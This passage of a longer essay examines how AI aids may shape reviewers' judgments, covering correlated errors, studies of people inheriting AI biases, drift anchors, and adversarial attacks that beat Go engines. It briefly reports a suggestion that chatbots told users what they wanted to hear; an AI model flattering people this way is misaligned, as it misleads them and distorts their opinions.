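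Dietrich and Spiekermann had already proved a jury theorem with a similar limit in 2013. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* summarizes the limit as "the group cannot beat the facts". It also explains why it is hard to remove such limits by assuming that voters are independent. To make voters independent, we have to hold fixed all the causes they share, and the more of these we hold fixed, the more likely it is that some combination of them misleads everyone. An AI aid could add to these misleading combinations by giving weak plans the features that its users have learned to associate with careful thought.

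### A constant tilt

A bias that all reviewers share equally is worse, because it can produce a false result without any sign of dependence. Suppose the aid has no effect on the quality of the pages, and 400 reviewers each report how many points better they find the aided ones. They all overrate the aided pages by 5 points, and their individual noise has a standard deviation of 20. The average report is about 5, with a standard error of 20/√400 = 1. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3 to 7, which excludes the true effect of 0.

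A larger panel makes this mistake more likely. The false effect would be statistically significant about a quarter of the time with 25 reviewers, about 70% of the time with 100, and almost always with 400.

The reviewers' noise is independent in this example, so their effective number is the full 400. The tilt doesn't lower that number because it is the same on every aided page, and correlation only reflects errors that vary. The tilt does vary across a mixture of aided and unaided pages, but if single ratings also have 20 points of noise, a 5-point tilt raises their error correlation only to about 0.015. If aided and unaided judges lean equally, own-side preference is also zero.

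Reading more pages does not reduce the tilt either, although it does help with errors about particular pages. At r = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 20, the reviewers' shared error on one page has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 20²), or about 11 points. If the mistakes on different pages are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average shared error over 100 aided pages falls to about 1.1 points, but the tilt is still 5 points.

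Sixteen reviewers with no tilt would typically miss the true effect by 20/√16 = 5 points. An evaluator would therefore do better with 17 such reviewers than with any number who share the tilt.

### When a shared aid makes errors less alike

A shared AI aid can also make a panel more independent. He, Li and colleagues (*Tool and tutor?*, 2025) taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. During a training workshop, a random half saw AI annotations on ten example cases. All the trainees then judged 30 new scans, and a new random half of them had AI help, which made four groups of 84. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the correct diagnosis for each scan, and the AI got 25 of the 30 right.

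For each mistake a trainee made, the researchers counted how many others in the group had made the same one, and averaged the counts. They also formed every possible committee of three within each group and compared the accuracy of each committee's majority vote with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. They call the shortfall the dependence penalty.

| AI available | Individual accuracy | Common-error score | Committee accuracy | If independent | Penalty (points) |
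|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 47.1 | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Task only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

The common-error score fell from 47.1 without AI to 21.2 with AI in both phases. Part of this drop occurred because people made fewer errors. If the errors had been spread randomly across scans, the scores would have been about 27 without AI and 16 with AI in both phases. But the dependence penalty, which accounts for individual accuracy, also fell.

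The trainees who had AI only in training are the closest match to reviewers with absorbed standards, since they learned from an AI and then judged the scans alone. They became more accurate, but their penalty rose to 6.4 points, perhaps because the annotated examples had taught them all to look for the same things. In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, some used AI for 15 scans and then lost it. On the next 15 scans their penalty was 2.6 points, against 5.2 for trainees who had never had AI. Learning from an AI therefore doesn't always make people's later errors more alike, and practising on real cases with its advice may make them less alike than studying its examples does.

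A shared aid can remove common errors or add them, depending on which cases it gets right and who follows it. Suppose a share q of reviewers would get a case wrong on their own, and a share f adopt the aid's answer whether or not it is right. The share who are wrong becomes (1 − f)q if the aid is right and (1 − f)q + f if it is wrong.

Suppose 70% of reviewers would misjudge a misleading plan on their own. If the aid is right and 40% of reviewers follow it, only 42% are wrong, so the majority is now correct. On an ordinary plan that 20% would misjudge on their own, a wrong aid that 40% follow raises the share who are wrong to 52%, creating an error that most reviewers share. The aid lowers the floor on the panel's error rate if it corrects the majority on more plans than it misleads them on.

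The trainees' AI aid was right about most scans. Trainees who had it during the task gave a different answer in about two thirds of the judgments where it was wrong, and in only 16% to 23% of those where it was right. They could examine each scan themselves, they knew that the AI made mistakes, and the best performers won prizes.

These results are good evidence that a shared aid doesn't have to make its users' errors more alike, at least when they can check it. They are less reassuring about an aid that changes what people count as good work. Whether a nodule is malignant doesn't depend on what anyone has learned to prefer, so following an accurate AI brings trainees closer to the truth. But if an aid teaches reviewers to reward tables of options, following it more closely may only strengthen that bias.

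### Keeping judgments separate

The easiest protection is for each reviewer to record a score and a short reason before talking to the others or seeing any AI assessment. The evaluator should keep these first scores even if reviewers later change their minds. Discussion may improve the final verdict, because reviewers learn what others noticed. But it also gives them the same sources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so their later scores represent fewer independent opinions.

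Mixing different kinds of reviewers can help too. When Hossain and colleagues added five judges based on small models to six based on leading models, the effective number of independent opinions doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two kinds of model shared few errors. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the best three models did better on their own. A panel of social workers and former carers might gain similarly if both groups are competent to answer the question.

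An evaluator who wants an AI's opinion can collect it as a separate vote. In a "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *The hybrid confirmation tree* on six sets of existing judgments, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. The method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. In their mathematical model, the more correlated human and AI judgments are, the less room the method has to beat both the human majority and the AI.

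*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The comparison used ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points overall.

Most of the tree's advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person disagreed. People who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer in only 34% of these cases, whereas the second person in the tree independently chose it in 71%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. In those cases, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

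The first situation made up 21% of all cases and the second 13%. The tree gained about 8 points from the first and lost about 4 from the second. At these rates, the tree would do worse than advice if the AI were wrong in more than about 53% of disagreements.

The second person did badly on the cases the AI got wrong, even without seeing its answer, apparently because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. Keeping reviewers from seeing the AI's answer prevents copying but doesn't remove errors that people and AI already share. A reviewer who has absorbed an AI's standards will tend to agree with it on the pages where those standards are wrong, and under the tree their shared answer is accepted without another review. An evaluator who uses the tree on the carers' pages should therefore also send a random share of the agreed cases to a second reviewer, preferably one who rarely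 uses AI.

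## Testing whether reviewers have absorbed the aid's standards

Someone who rarely uses AI makes a good second reviewer only if her standards differ from the aid's. She may have picked up the aid's standards anyway, from colleagues' care plans or from templates that a chatbot drafted. An evaluator can test for this in four ways, from weakest to strongest: comparing heavy AI users with light ones, comparing reviewers' mistakes with the models' mistakes, tracking judgments of the same item from before AI arrived until after, and randomly assigning people to be exposed to AI before they judge without it.

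### Comparing heavy and light users

The evaluator asks reviewers how much they use chatbots, gives them all the same pages, and checks whether heavy users prefer the aided pages by a wider margin. This takes almost no extra work, but, as with cross-judging between existing users and non-users, people may use AI because they already like its style. Adjusting for age, education and profession removes only the differences the evaluator has measured, and evaluators rarely measure a taste for tidy plans.

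A small difference between heavy and light users isn't reassuring either. In the worked example of cross-judging, judges who held the aided standard preferred aided pages by 12 points, and the other judges preferred them by 2. If 80% of heavy users and 60% of light users hold the aided standard, heavy users prefer aided pages by an average of 10 points and light users by 8. That two-point difference would be hard to detect, even though most people in both groups have absorbed the standard.

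The comparison is better when who uses AI doesn't depend on personal preference. For example, if one council gave its social workers a chatbot in 2024 and a similar neighbouring council did not, the evaluator could compare the two workforces.

### Comparing reviewers' mistakes with the models'

Reviewers who have taken their standards from AI should also make some of its mistakes. Testing for these shared mistakes requires items with known answers, as does estimating a panel's error correlation.

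Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 between AI models' errors, cited earlier, is based on questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 settled yes-or-no questions. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a forecast of 70% for something that never happened has an error of +0.7. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

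The evaluator can therefore look for much the same pattern of mistakes whichever chatbot a reviewer uses. But two forecasters who answered 40% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Some of the 0.77 correlation may therefore reflect how little the models knew rather than shared misjudgments.

Spiro then compared the models' average error on each topic with the Metaculus community's, separately for questions settled before and after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. A positive error means the forecasts were too high on average.

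| Topic | Models' error | People's error before launch | People's error after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16 questions) | −8.1 (8 questions) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31 questions) | +2.7 (15 questions) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34 questions) | +16.8 (6 questions) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20 questions) | +1.7 (11 questions) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90 questions) | −6.5 (19 questions) |

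Over the five topics, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with errors that forecasters made before ChatGPT launched, so the forecasters could not have got them from ChatGPT. Spiro attributes the correlation to common inheritance, meaning that the models learned from the same news and public debate as the forecasters. Similarly, a social worker and a chatbot might both overlook the risk of falls at night because the textbooks omit it. An evaluator who found such a correlation today, without the dates, might well conclude that people had absorbed the models' biases.

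After the launch the correlation was −0.28, but five topics are too few to show that people had moved away from the models. Spiro found that chance could easily produce a change of this size (p = 0.92). The change also comes almost entirely from technology. Without that topic, the correlation is about 0.55 before the launch and 0.41 after it. Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew technology well may have learned to correct for AI's overconfidence, but eight questions are too few to establish that.

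The test is more useful if the evaluator looks for mistakes that models make but people did not make before they had AI. If people start making those mistakes, the reason cannot be that people and models learned them from the same sources.

### Following the same question across the arrival of AI

Metaculus keeps a history of each forecast, so Spiro could also follow individual questions. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the forecasts the models later produced (r = 0.20, p = 0.007).

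That alone does not show influence. If a peace deal becomes more likely, people will raise their forecasts, and a model that forecasts well will also give a high number. Spiro therefore separated movement towards the models from movement towards the eventual outcome:

change = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (model's forecast − old forecast).

If the community's forecast was 40%, the models' forecast was 60%, and the event happened, the equation predicts a rise of about 2.6 percentage points, of which the models account for less than half a point. The models' coefficient, 0.023, was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

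If the true coefficient is 0.023, a study of this size had a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would raise the chance to 80%, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300. The interval still rules out a large effect over this period, since at its upper end the community would have moved only 7% of the way to the models' forecasts.

The period was very short, though. The second forecast came as little as two months after the launch, and by then the community had moved only about 6% of the way towards the truth. Spiro's models were also newer than anything the forecasters could have consulted. And the forecasters were unusually good. Their average squared error was about half the best model's (0.084 against 0.161), so they had little reason to defer to AI. The result therefore provides little evidence about social workers who have used chatbots for three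 years.

Following the same item over time removes differences between items, but other things change too. Reviewers may mark a page down because professional guidance has changed, or because they have become harsher in general, as voters on the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena have. The evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without AI.

### ChatGPT's favourite words

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this for spoken English in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. To find the words ChatGPT uses more than people do, they had it polish texts that people had written and compared the versions. "Delve" ranked first, and the list also included "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

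Speakers might have used "delve" increasingly often even without ChatGPT, so the researchers built a "synthetic control" for it. This was a mix drawn from about 100 words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, weighted to match the use of "delve" as closely as possible in the four years before ChatGPT's release. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap between "delve" and the mix after the release.

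They then repeated the procedure for each of the comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. "Delve" stood out clearly from the comparison words in the academic talks (p = 0.010), and it diverged most from its control when the researchers used ChatGPT's true release date rather than other dates. Many of the top 20 words gained about 25% to 50% a year relative to their controls, though others did not change.

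Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped write. For the podcasts, the researchers kept only conversations between at least two people. Podcasts about business and education showed a significant rise in "delve" (p = 0.04 for each), as did those about science and technology (p = 0.03). Podcasts about sport (p = 0.66) and religion (p = 0.29) did not. None of the three increases would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five categories.

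Even a well-established change in reviewers' vocabulary would not show that their standards, the qualities they reward, had changed. A social worker may say "delve" because she heard it at a conference, and still mark down a care plan for never asking the father what he wants. The frequent AI users who were good at spotting AI articles knew such words well and treated them as signs of AI writing. Conversely, a reviewer could come to expect a table of options in every plan without picking up any new words.

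Yakura and colleagues say they do not know why people adopted the words. They say people may have picked up ways of thinking along with the words, but testing this would require measuring whether those people also came to rate AI-style reasoning more highly.

Word counts also go out of date as models change. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 polished scientific abstracts, the odds of "delve" appearing were more than 300 times those in the human versions. With GPT-4o, they were about 40 times as high. If people stop saying "delve", they may just be following newer models.

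Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that reasoning is becoming more uniform too. Their article, an opinion piece that reviews other research, cites experiments in which people who used ChatGPT for creative work produced more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. It also cites evidence that texts polished by AI reveal less about their authors' personality and politics. These findings concern what people produce with AI's help. The evidence on reasoning is mainly about the models, whose answers vary less than people's.

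Sourati and colleagues also claim that language models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". This claim is very close to the idea of absorbed standards, but they infer it from those findings, and none of the experiments above measured it. Their warning that billions of users may gradually come to think alike is a forecast, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked people's reasoning strategies over years of AI use. The article gives evaluators a good reason to test reviewers' standards, but it doesn't estimate how far those standards have moved.

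### Exposing people to AI at random

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use the AI or not, so the two groups should not differ in taste beforehand. They can switch the AI off before the judging so that nobody uses it while judging. If they also give the AI a mistake that people would rarely make on their own, common inheritance cannot explain why people make it afterwards.

Vicente and Matute (2023) did all three in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants pretended to be doctors and sorted images of tissue by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI advised half of them on 60 samples. It was always wrong about the ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about the rest. Then everyone sorted 25 more samples without help. People who had worked with the AI misjudged 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared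 with 5% for those who had not.

In another experiment, all participants worked both with and without the AI, in random order. Those who had the AI first misjudged 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% afterward without it. Those who started without the AI misjudged only 7% before they used it.

The unaided rounds also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the sorting rule gave no answer. People who had already used the AI sorted 58% of them in the direction of its bias in the first of these experiments and 74% in the second, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had not. This result is the most like an absorbed standard, because people applied what they had learned from the AI to cases it had never judged.

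Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, ran a similar experiment with 86 medical students. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, report that the effect was even larger. The students who had used the AI also made slightly fewer mistakes than the others on the samples it had judged correctly. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single change could explain both results. If the students saw the samples as well as before but had learned to call a sample positive at 40% dark cells instead of just over 50%, they would make more mistakes on the 40/60 samples and fewer on the 60/40 ones.

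Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning about possible AI bias and mistakes prevents this. The table shows how often people misjudged the critical samples once the AI was off.

| Experiment | People in experiment | After using the AI | Without having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second | 199 | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third | 197 | 33% | 7% |
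| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 86 | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third, no warning | 243 | 24% | 6% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third, warning | 243 | 15% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The nine-point gap between the warned group and the never-aided group missed significance only because of a strict correction for many comparisons, without which its p-value would be about 0.04. An earlier experiment with 198 people gives better evidence that warnings reduce mistakes. A warning did not clearly stop people from carrying the AI's bias over to the ambiguous samples in either experiment, so an evaluator should not count on one to restore a reviewer's standards.

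*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports similar effects in other tasks. In one, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They then looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

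In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right before seeing an AI's estimate. An AI whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised people's own estimates by about two points. An accurate AI reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so exposure can also improve judgment, as it did for the trainees who learned to read lung scans with AI. People believed the accurate AI had influenced them more, although both AIs had influenced them equally. Asking reviewers whether AI has changed their standards is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

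AI aids can also change people's opinions. Sourati and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that researchers had built to favour one side. The writers tended to take the assistant's side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted. But someone can change her opinion about social media without changing what she considers a good argument.

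### How long the effects last

These experiments show that brief exposure to AI can change people's later judgments, but mostly over a span of minutes. The 2026 tissue experiment with 243 people took about 13 minutes. Vicente and Matute acknowledged in their first study that some people may simply have needed time to get used to working alone. If so, the effect should fade quickly, whereas a learned criterion could last. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long their effects persist.

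Most longer studies have not measured whether people absorb an AI's standards. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 375 people who firmly believed a myth about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that argued against it, some read a textbook correction, and some talked with an AI about a neutral subject. Two months later, the first two groups still believed the myth less than the third, so both a single AI conversation and a textbook correction can have a lasting effect on a belief. The study did not test whether people had changed how they judge evidence.

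*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because its participants judged whether new items were true or false. Their accuracy without AI, measured after they had used it in the same session, fell steadily over four weeks. The decline could mean they were applying worse criteria or making less effort.

Most other experiments that remove access to AI measure skill, and their results conflict. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a series of experiments with 1,222 people, participants who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no such harm, and less-educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher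 afterwards.

A well-known school experiment found that pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on an exam taken without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that this result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the small number of classrooms (44), with the p-value rising from 0.02 to about 0.11. Even if the effect is real, a reviewer can get worse at mathematics without changing what she counts as a correct answer.

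### Testing the reviewers' own standards

To test standards directly, the carers' evaluator could recruit 200 social workers and give a random half of them the aid for a month, to use on decisions unrelated to ageing parents. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) recommends testing people's unaided judgment months after practice and on topics they have not practised. The evaluator would therefore take the aid away, wait three months, and ask both groups to choose from pairs of short care plans that a person had written for the test. In each pair, one plan would contain a table of options and the other would describe a talk with the parent.

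The evaluator should vary whether the plan with the table is the safer one. If it always were, a reviewer who had learned to like tables would seem to have become better at judging safety. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a diagnosis experiment with a similar problem. People who had received feedback while working with an AI later got 56% of the cases with a hidden sign right, compared with 46% to 48% for people who had received only advice. But the correct answer to all these cases was "positive", so people who had just become readier to say "positive" would also have scored higher. On the other cases, the feedback group did slightly worse.

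If the exposed half chose the plan with the table 65% of the time and the other half 50%, the evaluator could conclude that the aid had taught some reviewers in the exposed half to prefer tables. A smaller difference would be harder to interpret because the experiment, like cross-judging, becomes less sensitive when more reviewers already have the preference. If a month with the aid gives the preference to 30% of the reviewers who lack it, the share who have it rises by 30 percentage points if nobody had it before, but by only 6 if 80% did.

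If the unexposed half also choose the table 80% of the time, many reviewers probably had the preference before the study. They may have learned it from chatbots over the past three years or from their own teachers decades ago. Telling these apart requires evidence of how social workers judged such plans before chatbots existed.

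## Tying the review to references the aid has not changed

An anchor is a reference that the aid has not changed, such as a record of how social workers marked care plans in 2019. An evaluator needs one when every available reviewer may have adopted the aid's standards, because comparing them with each other can't show how far their standards have shifted together. Different anchors correct different kinds of drift, and most become less useful over time.

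### Fixed items

The easiest anchor to set up is a group of pages that every panel rates. Suppose that carers write without the aid in the first year and with it in the second. Before the first review, the evaluator puts aside 20 older pages and mixes them, unmarked, into both years' reviews. The older pages average 60 out of 100 in the first year and 54 in the second, while the new pages average 68 and then 64. The older pages have not changed, so the reviewers must have become about six points harsher. Although the new pages' average fell by four points, their lead over the older pages grew from 8 points to 10.

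Like own-side preference, this two-point gain combines four averages, so the evaluator would need thousands of ratings to be sure of it.

Judges really do drift in this way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", but the share kept rising:

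| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same pair, easy requests in English | 1.30 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder requests explain little of the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the requests' language, subject, difficulty and length. Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's expectations of all models. That seems likely, but the models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew over those months could explain the rise equally well. We also can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more of an answer or just read it more closely.

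The researchers then tested whether unchanged models could serve as anchors for each other. For each of 18 models, they estimated how much the "both are bad" rate had changed by each month on pairs without that model, and subtracted that change from the rate on the model's own pairs. For example, if the rate on the other pairs was 10 points higher in June than in January, they subtracted 10 points from the model's June rate. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that seemed to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three.

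The correction works for severity because harsher voters reject every model's answers more often, and by roughly similar amounts. It can't remove a shared change in the kind of answer people prefer. If all voters came to like long answers, wordy models would win more often, and subtracting the same number from every model's score would leave them ahead. Likewise, adding six points back to both the aided and the unaided pages doesn't change the gap between them. Fixed pages are therefore most useful for comparing years, for instance when everyone has the aid and the only unaided pages are old ones.

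Preferences on Chatbot Arena held steady in 2024. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January, to within about two percentage points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. A stable ranking shows only that voters' taste was not changing much at the time. Voters who had all learned to like a certain style before 2024 would have produced an equally stable ranking, and 92% of the votes were cast in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch.

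Fixed pages become less useful as reviewers start to recognise them, so the evaluator should keep some in reserve. The pages also go out of date. If a home-care service in an old plan has since closed, reviewers may mark the plan down for that, which would look as if they had become harsher. Reviewers may also mistake an unfamiliar style for a machine's. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two humanities scholars tried to tell Victorian prose from a model's imitation, and each mistook about 40% of the genuine excerpts for machine text. Care plans from 2019 are much more familiar than Victorian prose, but it is still worth including them when reviewers guess which pages involved AI.

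Finally, some drift is legitimate. If families now need more from a care plan than they used to, a harsher verdict is correct. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected figures together.

### Judgments recorded before the aid spread

To detect a change in preference, the evaluator needs old judgments as well as old pages. Suppose a social work college kept 40 plans from 2019 together with their marks, and today's reviewers mark them again without seeing the old marks:

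| Plans from 2019 | Average mark in 2019 | Average mark today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with a table of options | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| 20 that describe a talk with the parent | 66 | 58 | −8 |

Today's reviewers score plans two points lower on average than reviewers did in 2019, but the change is not uniform. Plans that describe a talk scored 8 points higher than the others in 2019 and now score 4 points lower, a change of 12 points.

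The evaluator can use this change to estimate how the 2019 markers would have scored new pages. Suppose 80% of the aided pages and 30% of the unaided ones have a table, and the rest describe a talk. The change in taste then accounts for 12 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 6 points of the aided pages' lead, so a lead of 9 points today would have been about 3 in 2019. The estimate assumes that reviewers' taste has changed by the same amount for new plans as for old ones, and that no other preference has changed. It doesn't show that AI caused the change.

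Asking experienced social workers how they would have marked the plans in 2019 is no substitute, because people apply today's standards when they recall the past. The then-test fails for the same reason. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which people consistently say that others used to be kinder and more honest. Yet in surveys repeated over the years, people have rated the morality of their own time about the same. The surveys reveal the illusion because researchers recorded the answers at the time.

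Judgments recorded before the aid spread don't drift, but nobody can collect more of them. They cover only the questions people asked at the time, and each year fewer of those questions resemble the ones an evaluator wants to ask.

### Earlier human processes

An evaluator can also compare how an aid changes people's minds with how an older process changed them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the older process. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the survey again. The paper draws on four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 policy proposals on subjects such as tax, energy, voting and AI chatbots.

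They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned three quarters of them to discuss one of the same topics with one of six AI models. The rest talked with a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

Across the proposals, people who discussed the topic with an AI tended to change their minds in the same direction as the poll participants had. The association was significant for the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so chatting with an AI about something else does not explain it. The low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not measure how closely the two sets of changes match. Some of the match may arise because the models learned from much the same public debate that the experts and briefing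 materials drew on.

The result on polarisation was the opposite. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls. After the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 for the policy questions and 0.10 for those about chatbots, although the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but not after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a group of strangers with opposing views is less likely to do.

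The six models changed people's opinions in very similar ways, but participants rated them quite differently. For example, they rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. How much people liked a conversation was therefore a poor guide to how it influenced them.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. All the participants were American, and the idea that deliberation is a good influence comes from Western liberal democracy. An AI might also influence people better than a poll does, for instance by giving them a fact that the poll's experts left out. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. They advise against training models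 to match the polls, and treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning to look more closely.

Old polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and they say the benchmark needs a continual supply of new polls. But participants in new polls may use AI, and how this distorts the comparison depends on when they use it.

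Suppose that deliberation lowers support for a proposal by 0.5 points and talking with an AI raises it by 0.7, so that the benchmark gives a warning. In a future poll, some participants might go through the briefing with a chatbot. If a share u of them change their minds as AI users do, the poll's average change is

−0.5(1 − u) + 0.7u = −0.5 + 1.2u.

Once u passes about 42%, the poll also shows rising support. The warning disappears, although the AI influences people exactly as before.

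AI use before the first survey can have the opposite effect. If all the participants had already discussed the proposal with a chatbot, support would start 0.7 points higher. If deliberation still led them to the same final opinion, the poll would show a fall of 1.2 points instead of 0.5, and the AI would look worse. On a proposal where deliberation and AI each raise support by 0.5 points, the poll would show no change, so the two would no longer appear to agree.

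A ban on devices during the discussions would stop live use but not the influence of earlier use. The polls from 2019 and 2021 avoid both problems because they predate ChatGPT. For the carers, a similar reference might be family meetings that a trained mediator led in those years, if someone recorded what each family wanted before and after.

### Outcomes in the world

Fixed pages, old marks and polls all depend on somebody's opinion. Events can provide a firmer check, as when Spiro compared forecasts with what happened. The board game Go is useful for studying this because its rules determine who has won and its professionals have learned a great deal from AI. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train every day with programs such as KataGo, and the top-ranked player, Shin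 Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice of move over 37% of the time.

Ordinary games don't necessarily test what players have learned from these programs, known as engines. If two professionals have learned the same mistaken view of a position from an engine, one of them still wins, and the mistake may never cause either of them to lose a game. Games between professionals also can't show that the whole profession has improved, because every win is another professional's loss.

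Some researchers grade the players' moves with an engine instead. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) did this for more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and reports that play improved significantly after AlphaGo. Play probably did improve, since engines play far better than people. But an engine's grade isn't an independent reference for players who learned from engines. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a player who copies the AI's move gets a perfect score by definition, even if the AI is wrong.

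Engines are sometimes badly wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. The program got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won over 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human, but lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

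One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others have since used it against several other leading engines. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Several engines shared it, so checking KataGo's moves with a second engine would not necessarily have revealed it. Finding it took a deliberate search for failures and a rule for deciding who had won.

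The weakness has been hard to remove. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include such positions in its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a retrained attacking program beat a May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games. The researchers also tried nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn, and then a different type of neural network. New attackers beat both the retrained defender and the new network, mostly with variations on the same trick, which people find easy to counter.

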